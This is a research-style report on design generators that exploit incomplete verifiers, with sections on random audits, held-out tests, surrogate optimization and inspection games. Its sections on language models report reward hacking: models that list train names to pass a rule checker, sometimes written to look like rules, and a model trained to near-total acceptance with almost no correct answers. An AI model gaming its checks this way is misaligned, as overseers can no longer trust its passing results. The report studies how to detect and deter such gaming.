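# Random Audits, Inspection Games and Held-Out Tests for Design Generators That Exploit Their Verifiers

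## Design generators, compliance verifiers and three kinds of extra check

A design generator is a computer system that proposes designs, such as machine parts, chip layouts or programs. Its operators optimize it, by training, search or selection, to score well on a check. The check is usually automatic because a generator can produce far more designs than engineers could examine. A *compliance verifier* is the automatic check that every design must pass, and it takes few resources to run. It covers only part of what users require of the design, and a generator optimized against it tends to produce designs that pass the check but don't meet the requirement it is meant to test.

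Verifiers stay incomplete partly because thorough evaluation takes time and money. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 275 papers on generative AI in software, computer architecture and chip design, and finds throughout that generators have become fast while evaluation remains slow, expensive, noisy or incomplete. Engineers therefore fall back on quick substitutes. For example, chip designers often score a layout by its estimated wire length, which is quick to compute and correlates with later results but leaves out congestion, signal timing and power integrity.

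A *strong check* is a slower, more expensive and more complete test, such as a full simulation, a physical test or an expert review. Operators can run it on only some designs. Random audits, held-out or rotating tests, and sampled human review are three ways to add to the verifier without running the strong check on every design. Much of the theory behind them comes from the inspection of people, firms and states, which know they may be inspected, whereas a design generator may not have that information.

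### What a verifier covers

In *PhyCAD*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write short programs that build a solid part in computer-aided design (CAD) software. Each prompt describes a shape in words and gives ranges for its overall dimensions, a load, and upper limits on stress, displacement and mass. The verifier runs the program, confirms that it yields a valid solid, compares the outer dimensions with the permitted ranges, and checks for the required features. It then uses finite element analysis, which divides the solid into small elements and computes how they deform under the load. A design passes if it clears every stage.

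That check is demanding for the field, where many systems score only how closely a design resembles a reference shape, but it still leaves out a great deal. Every part is made of the same structural steel. The simulation fixes one end of the part and pulls the other with a single force of 100 kilonewtons, and it assumes small deformations and a steady load. The stress figure is a 99th percentile by volume, so a part can pass with up to one percent of its material over the limit. Cui and colleagues set the limits by raising a reference part's measured values by 10 percent and rounding up.

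### Search, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

In search, a program or an engineer runs the verifier on a design, changes the design in response to the result, and repeats. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents engineering briefs with listed load cases and pass/fail requirements. One brief was for the frame of an off-road vehicle. After each submission the agent received a report of failed requirements and measured margins, and it could try up to ten times. In the longest run, the average share of requirements met rose from 38.8 to 60.5 percent, and 9 of 50 designs met all of theirs. The language model stayed the same throughout. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested other search loops on programming tasks. One grows a tree of candidates by expanding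 the highest-scoring candidate into new branches, and another follows a single chain of revisions and keeps the best version so far.

Best-of-n selection is simpler. The generator produces *n* candidates, the verifier scores them all, and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. Because each score combines real quality with the verifier's error, this favours candidates that the verifier overrates as well as good ones, and a larger *n* makes a large overestimate more likely. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common result in which performance rises with *n* and then falls. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that choose among simulated actions. They added noise to the simulator's predicted object positions and kept only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions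 in which the chosen action actually broke a safety constraint rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator so that designs with high rewards become more probable. For each prompt, the generator produces several designs and the verifier gives each one a numerical reward. A common version weights each design by its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the generator produces four brackets for the same prompt, and two pass with a reward of 1 and two fail with a reward of 0. The average is 0.5, so each passing bracket gets a weight of +0.5, which makes it more probable, and each failing bracket gets −0.5, which makes it less probable. A passing bracket gets +0.5 even if it has a flaw that the verifier does not test for.

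Cui and colleagues used a graded form of this method, in which a design receives a higher reward the further it gets through the stages of the verifier. After training on four designs for each of some 62,000 prompts, one of their models met all requirements in 58 percent of test tasks, up from 37 percent. The trained model writes its designs without running a simulation. Whatever the verifier rewarded during training, rightly or wrongly, therefore persists in every later design, whereas a flaw favoured by search or best-of-n selection affects only the design selected.

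### The bracket example

This report uses one invented example throughout. A generator proposes load-bearing metal brackets, and its operators reward low mass. The compliance verifier simulates twelve listed load cases, one at a time, each at a listed temperature. The strong check repeats those simulations and adds combinations of loads and temperatures that are not on the list.

The case closely resembles a public contest that General Electric and GrabCAD, an online community of engineers, held in 2013 to redesign a bracket used for lifting jet engines. According to *SimJEB* (Whalen, Beyene and Mueller, 2021), entrants had to find the lightest bracket whose maximum stress in four specified load cases stayed below the yield stress of a titanium alloy, the point at which the metal deforms permanently. Whalen and colleagues later simulated 381 of the designs under each load case separately.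 *DeepJEB* (2024), a dataset of computer-generated brackets, uses loads from the same contest, including a vertical force of 35.6 kilonewtons and a horizontal force of 37.8 kilonewtons. *CAST* (2026), a generative model for such brackets, still uses the four load cases for its structural evaluation.

The contest also had a strong check. According to GE (2013), the organisers received nearly 700 designs, printed ten finalists in titanium alloy and pulled each on a testing machine with a force of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds. One failed, and the other nine went on to a twisting test. GrabCAD congratulated the winners on passing in simulation and, separately, those who had passed "during the real thing". Ten selected finalists are far too few to estimate a failure rate from, but the contest is relevant here because it used a cheap simulation for all the designs and an expensive physical test for a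 few.

In the invented case, suppose a thin rib in a bracket reaches 60 percent of its yield stress under load case 3 and 65 percent under load case 7, so it passes both. If the two loads stretch the rib in the same direction, their stresses add, and the rib reaches 125 percent and yields when both act at once. No listed case combines them. The *unchecked region* is the set of designs and operating conditions about which the compliance verifier gives no information. Here it includes every combined load and every temperature not on the list.

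This bracket is an *accepted error*, a design that passes the compliance verifier but violates the requirement. Papers on language models call it a reward hack, a term that implies intent, though an accepted error can occur without it. The *share of accepted errors*, *s*, is the fraction of passing designs that violate the requirement. If 1,000 brackets pass and 50 would fail in service, *s* is 0.05.

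The verifier's own results cannot reveal *s*. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this for a fixed verifier that rejects no correct answer in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a study of reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Two worlds can have the same generator and verifier, yet every accepted answer is correct in one while some are wrong in the other. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so the rewards, updates and complete training record follow the same probability distribution, and no monitor that reads only this record can tell the worlds apart. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model on a digit-replacement task whose verifier checked only the last two digits. The model reached 99.4 percent acceptance and 2.2 percent correctness, which puts *s* at about 98 percent. They designed the task to encourage the error by putting a partly wrong hint in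 every prompt, so the result shows how large the gap between acceptance and correctness can become, but not how large it usually is.

Information about *s* has to come from outside the verifier. An *audit* applies the strong check to a design that has already passed, and the *audit rate*, *q*, is the probability that a passing design is audited. With 1,000 passing brackets, *s* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.1, operators carry out about 100 audits and can expect to find 5 of the 50 accepted errors, while the other 45 go into service.

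### Three remedies

In random audits, operators choose passing designs at random for the strong check. They may only withdraw the brackets that fail, or they may also use the results in training. Training then has three rewards: the *pass reward* *a* for a design that passes without an audit, the *fail reward* *b* for one that the verifier rejects, and the *caught reward* *c* for an accepted error that an audit exposes. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write programs, with *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 0.5. They compared setting *c* equal to *b*, which treats an exposed error like any other failure, with a penalty of −2.5. A design that passes its audit keeps the pass reward.

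A *held-out test* is one whose content and results operators keep from the generator and the process that tunes it. For the bracket, they might set aside ten combined load cases and never use them in training, in search or to choose between two versions of the generator. Zhao and colleagues used held-out tests in their programming benchmark. For a database program, the visible tests try each type of query alone, and the hidden tests combine several types. The hidden tests add no new requirement, since the written specification already requires the features to work together. The *held-out gap* is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests of the same requirement. If 98 percent of brackets pass the twelve listed cases and 90 percent pass the hidden combinations, the gap is 8 percentage points. Rotating tests are held-out tests that operators replace from time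 to time, before knowledge of them leaks into the design process.

Machine learning papers often use "held-out" in a weaker sense. Cui and colleagues reserved 3,373 tasks for evaluation but scored them with the same verifier they used in training. Such a set measures how well the generator handles unfamiliar prompts, but it would miss faults in the region the verifier doesn't check, just as the training reward did.

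Sampled human review is a form of audit in which experts supply the strong check by examining some of the passing designs. Nobody has to write down the fault in advance. An engineer may notice that no spanner can reach one of the bolts, even if no test checks for spanner access. But people can also be misled. The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* discusses a hypothetical advanced AI system that designs a city's transit network, and argues that human approval is weaker evidence if the system contains a model of what people approve of, because that model may be why the design appeals to them. A milder version of the problem arises without any such model. When reviewers reject a design, engineers adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours designs that get past the reviewers.

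### Deterrence, detection and correction

*Deterrence* prevents violations by making the expected penalty outweigh the gain. *Detection* finds violations after they have happened. *Correction* trains the generator on the results of checks so that it produces fewer violations. An audit can have all of these effects or only one.

Nuclear inspection treats detection and deterrence as separate aims. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its safeguards document, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes, lists the timely detection of such diversion as an objective, along with "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Deterrence can succeed even if inspectors find nothing, because the risk of detection can keep a state from diverting material in the first place.

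Detection does not depend on the type of generator. If audits expose 5 faulty brackets, operators can withdraw them whether the designs came from search, best-of-n selection or a trained model. But detection does not change the generator, so at the same *s* its next 1,000 passing brackets will again contain about 50 accepted errors. Correcting the generator also requires feeding the audit results into the reward and using the reward to change the generator. Whether this works depends on the training algorithm as well as the audits.

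### Who or what is under inspection

A *strategic inspectee* is a party that knows or guesses the audit policy and chooses its conduct accordingly. Inspection games, the branch of game theory concerned with an inspector with limited resources and a party with a motive to cheat, assume such an inspectee. Suppose that cheating yields 1 if it goes unnoticed and −9 if an audit exposes it, while honest conduct yields 0. At an audit rate of 0.2, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. A firm that knows these numbers can calculate this in advance and stay honest, even if no inspector ever visits it.

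A *non-anticipating optimizer* forms no expectations about audits and changes only through selection or training on results, so announcing the audit rate has no effect on it. Training rewards an accepted error with *a*, the same as a sound design, until an audit catches the error. If a certain kind of faulty bracket makes up one in 1,000 passing designs and operators audit one in 100 at random, they will catch an example about once in every 100,000 passing designs, while training reinforces the faulty brackets they miss.

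Some of an inspector's usual worries matter less here because a non-anticipating optimizer does not conceal evidence, bribe the auditor or wait until the inspection is over. But gaps in audit coverage still do harm. If operators never audit brackets below a certain mass, accepted errors among the light brackets always receive *a*, while those among the heavy ones sometimes receive *c*. Training then shifts the generator's output towards light brackets, even without foresight.

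Theory built for strategic inspectees may therefore apply only in part to design generators. Results that depend on sampling alone, such as the expected number of faulty brackets in a random sample of a given size, hold whatever produced the designs. A result that depends on the inspectee anticipating audits, such as the audit rate at which cheating stops being worthwhile, holds for an optimizer only if training on caught and uncaught errors happens to produce the same behavior. Actual generators may also fall between strategic inspectees and simple optimizers, since a language model's training text includes human writing about audits and the model may behave differently when a prompt mentions one.

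## How optimization concentrates designs where the verifier does not look

Selection alone can turn a rare flaw into a common one. Suppose a generator proposes brackets at random, 1 percent of those that pass the verifier are accepted errors, and each accepted error is lighter than every sound bracket because its ribs are too thin for combined loads. Operators who keep the lightest of *n* passing brackets will keep an accepted error whenever the *n* include at least one. The chance that 100 passing brackets are all sound is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 percent, so the lightest of 100 is an accepted error about 63 percent of the time. With 10 brackets the figure is about 10 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. This can happen without any change in the generator, and without it having a goal, a model of the verifier or a memory of earlier results.

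This concentration depends mainly on the second assumption. If accepted errors have the same average weight and spread as sound brackets, choosing the lightest picks an error 1 percent of the time for any *n*. If they are all heavier, selection removes them. Errors therefore concentrate only when the flaw tends to improve the score. This is often the case with engineering objectives, because material that protects against an untested condition adds mass without helping the design pass the verifier.

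Structural engineers knew of this effect long before today's generators. A truss is a frame of straight bars joined at their ends. If every listed load is vertical, a bar that only braces the frame sideways carries no force, and an algorithm that minimizes material removes it. The truss may then fold under a small sideways push. *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1997) proposed optimizing a truss's rigidity under small "occasional" loads as well as the listed ones.

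### Optimizing against a surrogate

Many design generators rely on a *surrogate*, a statistical model that engineers fit to the results of full simulations. It predicts in milliseconds what a simulation may take hours to compute. Its prediction equals the true value plus an error, so an optimizer can reduce predicted stress by lowering either the true stress or the error. Suppose the surrogate correctly predicts that bracket A reaches 80 percent of its yield stress, but predicts 70 percent for bracket B, which actually reaches 110 percent. The optimizer picks B because its predicted stress is lower, even though B fails.

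Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, set this out for inverse design, in which engineers specify a response *u*\* and look for a design *a* that produces it. Let *F*(*a*) be the true response, *F*θ(*a*) the surrogate's prediction, and Δ(*a*) = *F*(*a*) − *F*θ(*a*) the difference between them. Then

‖*F*(*a*) − *u*\*‖² = ‖*F*θ(*a*) − *u*\*‖² + 2⟨*F*θ(*a*) − *u*\*, Δ(*a*)⟩ + ‖Δ(*a*)‖²

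The left side is the true squared error. The optimizer minimizes only the first term on the right. If that term reaches zero, the middle term is also zero and the true squared error equals ‖Δ(*a*)‖², which can be any size. Δ tends to be small for designs that resemble the training data and can be large for other designs.

The maximum harm depends on the surrogate's accuracy at the design the optimizer selects. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) bounds the gap between the apparent error and the true error by the size of the surrogate's mistake at that design. High average accuracy over many designs does not guarantee a small gap at the selected one.

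Yang and colleagues tested the effect by inferring how permeable a porous material is from the fluid pressure inside it. When they started from a random guess and followed the surrogate's gradient, the resulting pressure field had a relative error of 0.876. When they added a second model that kept the candidates close to the training data, the error was 0.023. The gap was much smaller on another dataset for the same problem, in which permeability took only two values. There the error was 0.052 without the second model and 0.011 with it.

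### The optimization illusion

Engineers normally test a surrogate on designs held out from its training data. *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of inductors on millimetre-wave chips, describes how a surrogate can do well on that test and still mislead the optimizer, a problem it calls the *optimization illusion*. The surrogate predicts that the optimized design meets its target almost exactly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows a large miss. This happens because the held-out designs come from the same distribution as the training designs, and the optimizer leaves that distribution, especially when searching for exceptional performance, which few training designs have. In one illustration, the predicted and simulated curves have nearly the same shape, but the peak has shifted far enough to miss the specification.

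Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, measured how often this can happen. They designed frequency-selective surfaces, patterned metal sheets that pass some radio frequencies and block others. Even with symmetry imposed, about 35 trillion designs are possible, and they trained their surrogate on 8,000 of them. Its average error on test designs was 0.02 to 0.03, well within their tolerance of 0.1 for a successful design. They then searched for designs with a particle swarm, in which many candidates move towards the best designs found so far. According to the surrogate, most runs ended with an error below 0.05. But when they checked the results with the full solver, only 10 percent of runs met the tolerance for a surface that blocks a band of frequencies, and none did for one that passes a band.

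When the full solver scored every candidate, 79 and 100 percent of runs succeeded. But Xue and colleagues also changed the search for that comparison, so that candidates no longer moved towards a single shared best design. With the surrogate still scoring, that change alone raised success to 28 and 99 percent. When candidates share a best design, one bad prediction can attract the whole swarm. The changed search also gave the solver more varied designs to check after each run, which may explain part of the gain.

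*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) optimizes an electronic power module by varying the ceramic material and the thickness of three layers, using surrogates fitted to a database of 60 simulated modules. Full simulation of 13 selected designs confirmed the predicted warpage to within 1.1 percent, but showed that the surrogate had underestimated ceramic stress by about 26 percent in the designs chosen for the lowest ceramic stress. Depending on the algorithm, 69 to 82 percent of the proposed designs had a layer within 1 percent of its permitted minimum or maximum thickness, where the database had the fewest examples.

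Ordinary testing did give a warning in this case. On 12 test designs, the surrogate explained 99 percent of the variation in warpage but only about 31 percent of that in ceramic stress. Cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data, had put this second figure at 81 percent. After Yeh added the checked designs to the training data and repeated the search, the underestimate fell to about 10 percent. The simulated stress changes by up to 16 percent with a finer mesh, so some of the mismatch may come from the simulation.

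The choice of objective also affects how large the error is for the best designs. *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic design, compares a fast neural model of wing sections with a more detailed solver. On a task that covers several operating points, the two differed by at most 2.67 percent for the best designs. When the objective was the ratio of lift to drag at one point, they differed by about 9 percent for the best design, because taking the ratio amplifies the errors in lift and drag.

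### Fidelity regret

These comparisons show how wrong a prediction was, but a designer may care more about how much better another design would have been. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, defines *fidelity regret* as the reference score of the best available design minus that of the design the low-fidelity simulator ranks first. Flynn divides this by the range of reference scores, so 0 means that the simulator ranked the best design first and 1 means that it ranked the worst first. If brackets score from 0 to 50 on a full strength test and the one ranked first scores 20, the regret is (50 − 20)/50 = 0.6.

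Flynn applied the measure to genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a cell carry out a logical function. An automatic verifier can confirm that a circuit computes the right function, but it gives every valid choice of genetic parts the same score, so a simulator has to rank them. The design space was small enough to score all 21,362 combinations of parts. Mean regret across 72 comparisons was 0.369, with regret of at least 0.5 in 25 comparisons and zero in only 6.

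The results differed sharply between requirements. For one library of yeast parts, mean regret was 0.113 when the reference measured the circuit's signal quality and 0.801 when it measured how much the circuit slows the cell's growth. The simulator does not model metabolic load, so it favoured parts that place a heavy load on the cell. Flynn built the reference scores from laboratory measurements of individual parts, without testing whole circuits, and the main count ignores the order of the parts. When order was included, regret remained in all eight cases tried, but its size changed considerably.

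A control in the same study separates the effect of a gap from the effect of optimization itself. Flynn used a low-compute simulator's score to select from one set of language-model proposals, then judged the selected designs against two references. Against growth burden, where the gap was large, more intensive search made the designs worse, raising regret from 0.558 to 0.674. Against a reference on which the design the simulator ranked highest was also the best, more intensive search improved the designs, lowering regret from 0.313 to 0.199.

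### Cases where the drift was small

Some generators produce results that full simulation largely confirms. Jeong, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels*, improved channel layouts by erasing patches and redrawing them with a generative model. A learned policy chose the patches, and a surrogate scored the results. They then ran full fluid simulations of 240 edited designs. In 116 of 120 comparisons, the surrogate and the simulation agreed on whether the policy had done better or worse than random editing. These comparisons reused 30 starting layouts, so they are weaker evidence than 120 independent comparisons. The policy's advantage was also unrelated to the size of the surrogate's error on each layout. If the policy owed its advantage to those errors, the two would probably be related.

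Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems*, optimized a car tailgate for low mass and low displacement under a twisting load. They rebuilt selected designs in the original CAD software and simulated them again. For the three designs reported in detail, mass and displacement both fell within the surrogate's 95 percent predictive intervals. One displacement prediction was off by 20.5 percent, but it was too high, so the design was stiffer than predicted.

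In both studies, the surrogate learned from designs that had already been fully analyzed, and the generator stayed near designs of that kind. Lee and colleagues trained their surrogate on the 189 of 200 sampled tailgates that had rebuilt and simulated successfully. Jeong and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 simulated layouts, and each edit had to leave a single continuous channel. The search was also limited. The cooling policy made 20 edits, accepting at most one candidate for each, and the surrogate steered the tailgate generator at a moderate strength. At higher strengths, more of the tailgate's dimensions moved towards their permitted limits.

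The same studies suggest that this reliability declines near or beyond the edge of the training data. The cooling surrogate's error more than tripled when its pressure predictions went beyond the training range. Jeong and colleagues also ran a much longer search, with 1,600 candidates per design, which pushed layouts towards the edge of that range. Simulation confirmed an improvement for medium and large redrawn patches, but not clearly for small ones. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in well control, with good agreement overall and larger deviations mainly near or outside the boundary of the training data.

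The tailgate search also left out the stress limit, which had no surrogate, so Lee and colleagues checked it only at the end. Two of the selected designs exceeded the limit, by less than 2 percent, and both were near the minimum-mass end of the range. Training on analysed designs kept these violations small but did not prevent them. Such training would not have helped with a load that the full analysis omitted, like the combined loads in the bracket example.

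### Listing the answers

Language models can exploit a verifier that checks only part of what the task requires, a gap unrelated to prediction error. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer assigned the right label to each train. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check without stating a rule.

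To detect answers that list names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answers again, because only a real rule would still work. Among 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini gave no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. More reasoning also raised its rate of correct rules on the hardest tasks from 8 to 44 percent. Models that had apparently not been trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers gave no lists, but neither did some of the models that had.

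Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model with identical settings, one on the original verifier and the other on the renaming test. A gap between scores on the two checks opened only in the copy trained on the original verifier, which supports the view that the choice of verifier caused it. They tested only one type of puzzle, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

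Some of the lists were written as rules, but these rules named particular cars. Helff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that optimization may also favour concealment. Selection is a simpler explanation, since the prompt asks for a rule and a list written as one still passes the verifier.

### What decides how strong the concentration is

In a simple model of how optimization pressure and verifier error combine, each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error by the verifier. Both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 points for quality and 5 for error. On average, the verifier then overrates the best-scoring of 10 candidates by 3.4 points and the best of 100 by 5.6. If the standard deviation of the error is also 10, it overrates the best of 100 by 17.7. In this model, doubling the standard deviation of the error increases the overrating more than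 taking ten times as many candidates.

The winner's true quality still rises with *n* in this model. It can fall when errors are rare but very large, as in the opening example or in a region with no training data. This is one reason good average accuracy gives so little protection against a strong optimizer.

The remaining factor is whether violating the requirement is easier or better rewarded than meeting it. If the reward includes mass or cost, a design can score higher by violating the requirement to save on either. Human designers respond to this incentive too. Some car makers reinforced the side of the car that a crash test struck and left the other side weaker. With a plain pass/fail reward, an accepted error scores no higher than a sound design, but it may be easier to produce. If 60 percent of a generator's attempts are sound and 2 percent are accepted errors, *s* is 2/62, or about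 3 percent. On a harder brief, where only 2 percent of attempts are sound and 2 percent are accepted errors, *s* is 50 percent.

This effect is most extreme in the train puzzles. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, solved 99 percent of the easiest tasks and listed names in none of them. On the hardest tasks, it found a real rule in 3 percent and listed names in 184 out of 250, so about 96 percent of its passing answers were accepted errors. Finding the rule had become much harder, but listing names had not. Tightening a bracket's mass limit may cause a similar shift even if the verifier's load cases stay the same, because sound brackets become rarer faster than unsound ones.

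## Inspection games: how often to audit someone who expects it

Suppose a human supplier, rather than a generator, designs the brackets. The supplier knows which twelve load cases the compliance verifier simulates, and could save money by thinning a rib that matters only under combined loads. Whether this is worth doing depends on the chance of an audit and how much the supplier would lose if caught. Deterrence economics and inspection game theory model this choice and give exact formulas for how often to audit.

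### Becker's deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

Let *g* be the supplier's gain from a violation that goes unnoticed, *L* the loss if an audit exposes it, and *q* the audit rate. A supplier who earns 0 by complying and cares only about the average payoff will violate if

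(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* > 0, or equivalently *q* < *g*/(*g* + *L*)

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 4, in thousands of dollars, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent. At an audit rate of 15 percent, a violator gains an average of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, or $250, per violation. At 25 percent, the violator loses an average of $250.

The formula assumes that an audit always exposes a violation. If the strong check misses one violation in five, the probability of catching the supplier falls from *q* to 0.8*q*, and a 25 percent audit rate is needed to have the same effect as a 20 percent rate with a perfect check.

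A heavier penalty allows a lower audit rate. If *L* is 99, auditing just over 1 percent of brackets is enough. Becker pointed out that catching fewer offenders saves money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is very severe punishment and very rare detection. But he also cited the common view among judges that certainty of detection deters more than severity. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk, because a rare, heavy penalty deters such people less than a frequent, light one with the same average penalty.

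### The two-by-two game

Becker's condition takes the audit rate as given, but inspectors respond to incentives too. Audits cost money and find nothing if everyone complies. Inspection games therefore treat the inspector as a second player. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control in the 1960s and describes its later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

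In the simplest version, the supplier decides whether to violate and the inspector decides whether to audit, and neither sees the other's choice first. An audit costs *e* and, if the bracket is faulty, prevents damage *D*.

| | Supplier complies | Supplier violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector audits** | supplier 0, inspector −*e* | supplier −*L*, inspector −*e* |
| **Inspector does not audit** | supplier 0, inspector 0 | supplier *g*, inspector −*D* |

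If *e* is less than *D*, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never audits, the supplier violates, which makes auditing worthwhile. But if the inspector then always audits, the supplier complies, and auditing wastes money. In the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone), both players choose at random.

Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between their two options, since a player who strictly preferred one would always take it. The supplier is indifferent at *q* = *g*/(*g* + *L*), the same as Becker's threshold. The inspector pays *e* for an audit and expects to lose *sD* without one, where *s* is the share of accepted errors, here the fraction of brackets on which the supplier commits a violation. The inspector is indifferent at *s* = *e*/*D*.

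With *e* = 1 and *D* = 10, the inspector audits 20 percent of brackets and the supplier violates on 10 percent. Of 1,000 brackets, 100 are faulty. The inspector audits 200 brackets and catches 20 of the faulty ones, and the other 80 faulty ones go into service. The audits cost 200 and the damage comes to 800, for a total of 1,000, the same as the cost of auditing every bracket.

### The paradox of penalties

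If the supplier's loss *L* rises from 4 to 9, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 1/10, but *s* remains 10 percent because neither *e* nor *D* has changed. The inspector now catches 10 of the 100 faulty brackets, and 90 go into service instead of 80. The total cost is still 1,000, since the inspector spends 100 less on audits and loses 100 more to damage.

If the supplier responded to the heavier penalty by violating less, audits would no longer be worth their cost. The inspector would audit less, and violating would become attractive again. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) applies this reasoning to the police and concludes that, under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties reduce enforcement and leave crime unchanged. To reduce crime, a government would have to change the payoffs of the police. In the bracket example, halving the cost of the strong check would reduce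 *s* to 5 percent, even with the supplier's payoffs unchanged.

The paradox holds only if the inspector does not profit from the penalty. In the model of ticket checks on public transport in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the transport company keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers it checks equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. Doubling the fine therefore halves both shares. If the fare is 3 euros, the fine 60 and the cost of a check 1.50, the company checks 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent evade the fare.

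The model also predicts that fines exactly cover the cost of checks. In Munich, the rate of checks was close to the one the formula gives, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could be checked, and that the checks took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel.

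In 1992, the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen disputed Tsebelis's result that penalties affect only the police's behavior. According to *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002), they argued that the police can announce a policy and stick to it, and that offenders usually choose how much to offend, not just whether to. Adding either assumption to the model lets penalties reduce crime. They also found that even when the players have only a few fixed options, a large enough change in penalties can shift them to a different equilibrium. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) replied with two further models, one with incomplete information and one with more strategies, in which penalties again affected only the police.

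Franckx analyzed the case in which a firm can choose among several levels of spending on compliance, each with its own fine, and the inspector can't commit to an inspection rate. In the mixed equilibria, the fines determine which levels the firm switches between, but the inspector's costs and benefits determine how often the firm chooses each. A small change in fines therefore doesn't change the firm's behavior, though a large one might lead a supplier who sometimes omits a rib to thin it instead.

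People in laboratory experiments do not behave quite as the equilibrium predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 participants make 5,880 decisions about whether to steal from each other or to pay for an inspection. A theft earned 5 points, and punishment took away 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. The theory predicted that the heavier punishment would cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent of decisions and leave theft at 50 percent. Both fell, and the effect on theft was stronger. Inspectors cut back less than predicted, so thieves faced a higher risk than in equilibrium.

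Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits in how people learn and decide, which they reproduced in computer simulations. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (*Encouraging Compliance*, 2014) also found in an experiment that fines deterred violations, though standard theory predicts this for their version of the game.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy peers who have done better, instead of calculating their best strategy. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium without settling on it. Inspections rise when crime is common, crime then falls, inspectors inspect less, and crime rises again. Over a full cycle, the average crime rate equals the equilibrium rate, so the penalty still does not affect the average.

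In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the options, and imitation cannot bring back something that nobody does. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that crime was then more likely to die out when penalties were either heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, and most likely to take over when they were in between. When inspectors were very scarce, the outcome depended on the initial crime rate instead of the penalty. Crime disappeared if it began above the level that makes inspections worthwhile, but if it began below that level, inspectors stopped inspecting and everyone became a criminal. A real inspector can resume audits at any time, but the example shows the danger of cutting an audit programme because it has stopped finding anything.

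### Announcing the rate and hiding the timing

In the two-by-two game, the supplier keeps violating because the inspector would stop auditing if violations disappeared. In 1966 Michael Maschler showed that an inspector who can commit to a policy in advance does better. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends it to repeated violations.

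Suppose that *L* is 4 and the inspector publicly commits to auditing 21 percent of brackets, just above the threshold. A violation earns the supplier 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05 on average, so the supplier always complies. For 1,000 brackets, the inspector pays 210 for audits and suffers no damage, compared with a total cost of 1,000 without commitment. If *L* is 9, an audit rate of 11 percent is enough and the cost falls to 110. Commitment removes the paradox of penalties because the inspector can use a heavier penalty to save on audits without encouraging violations.

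But the inspector has to keep auditing even though the audits find nothing. An inspector who made a new decision each time would skip the audit to save money, and a supplier who foresaw this would go back to violating. A contract, a treaty or a public procedure can make the commitment to keep auditing believable. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a device that randomly decides in each period whether to inspect, with a probability that can be verified.

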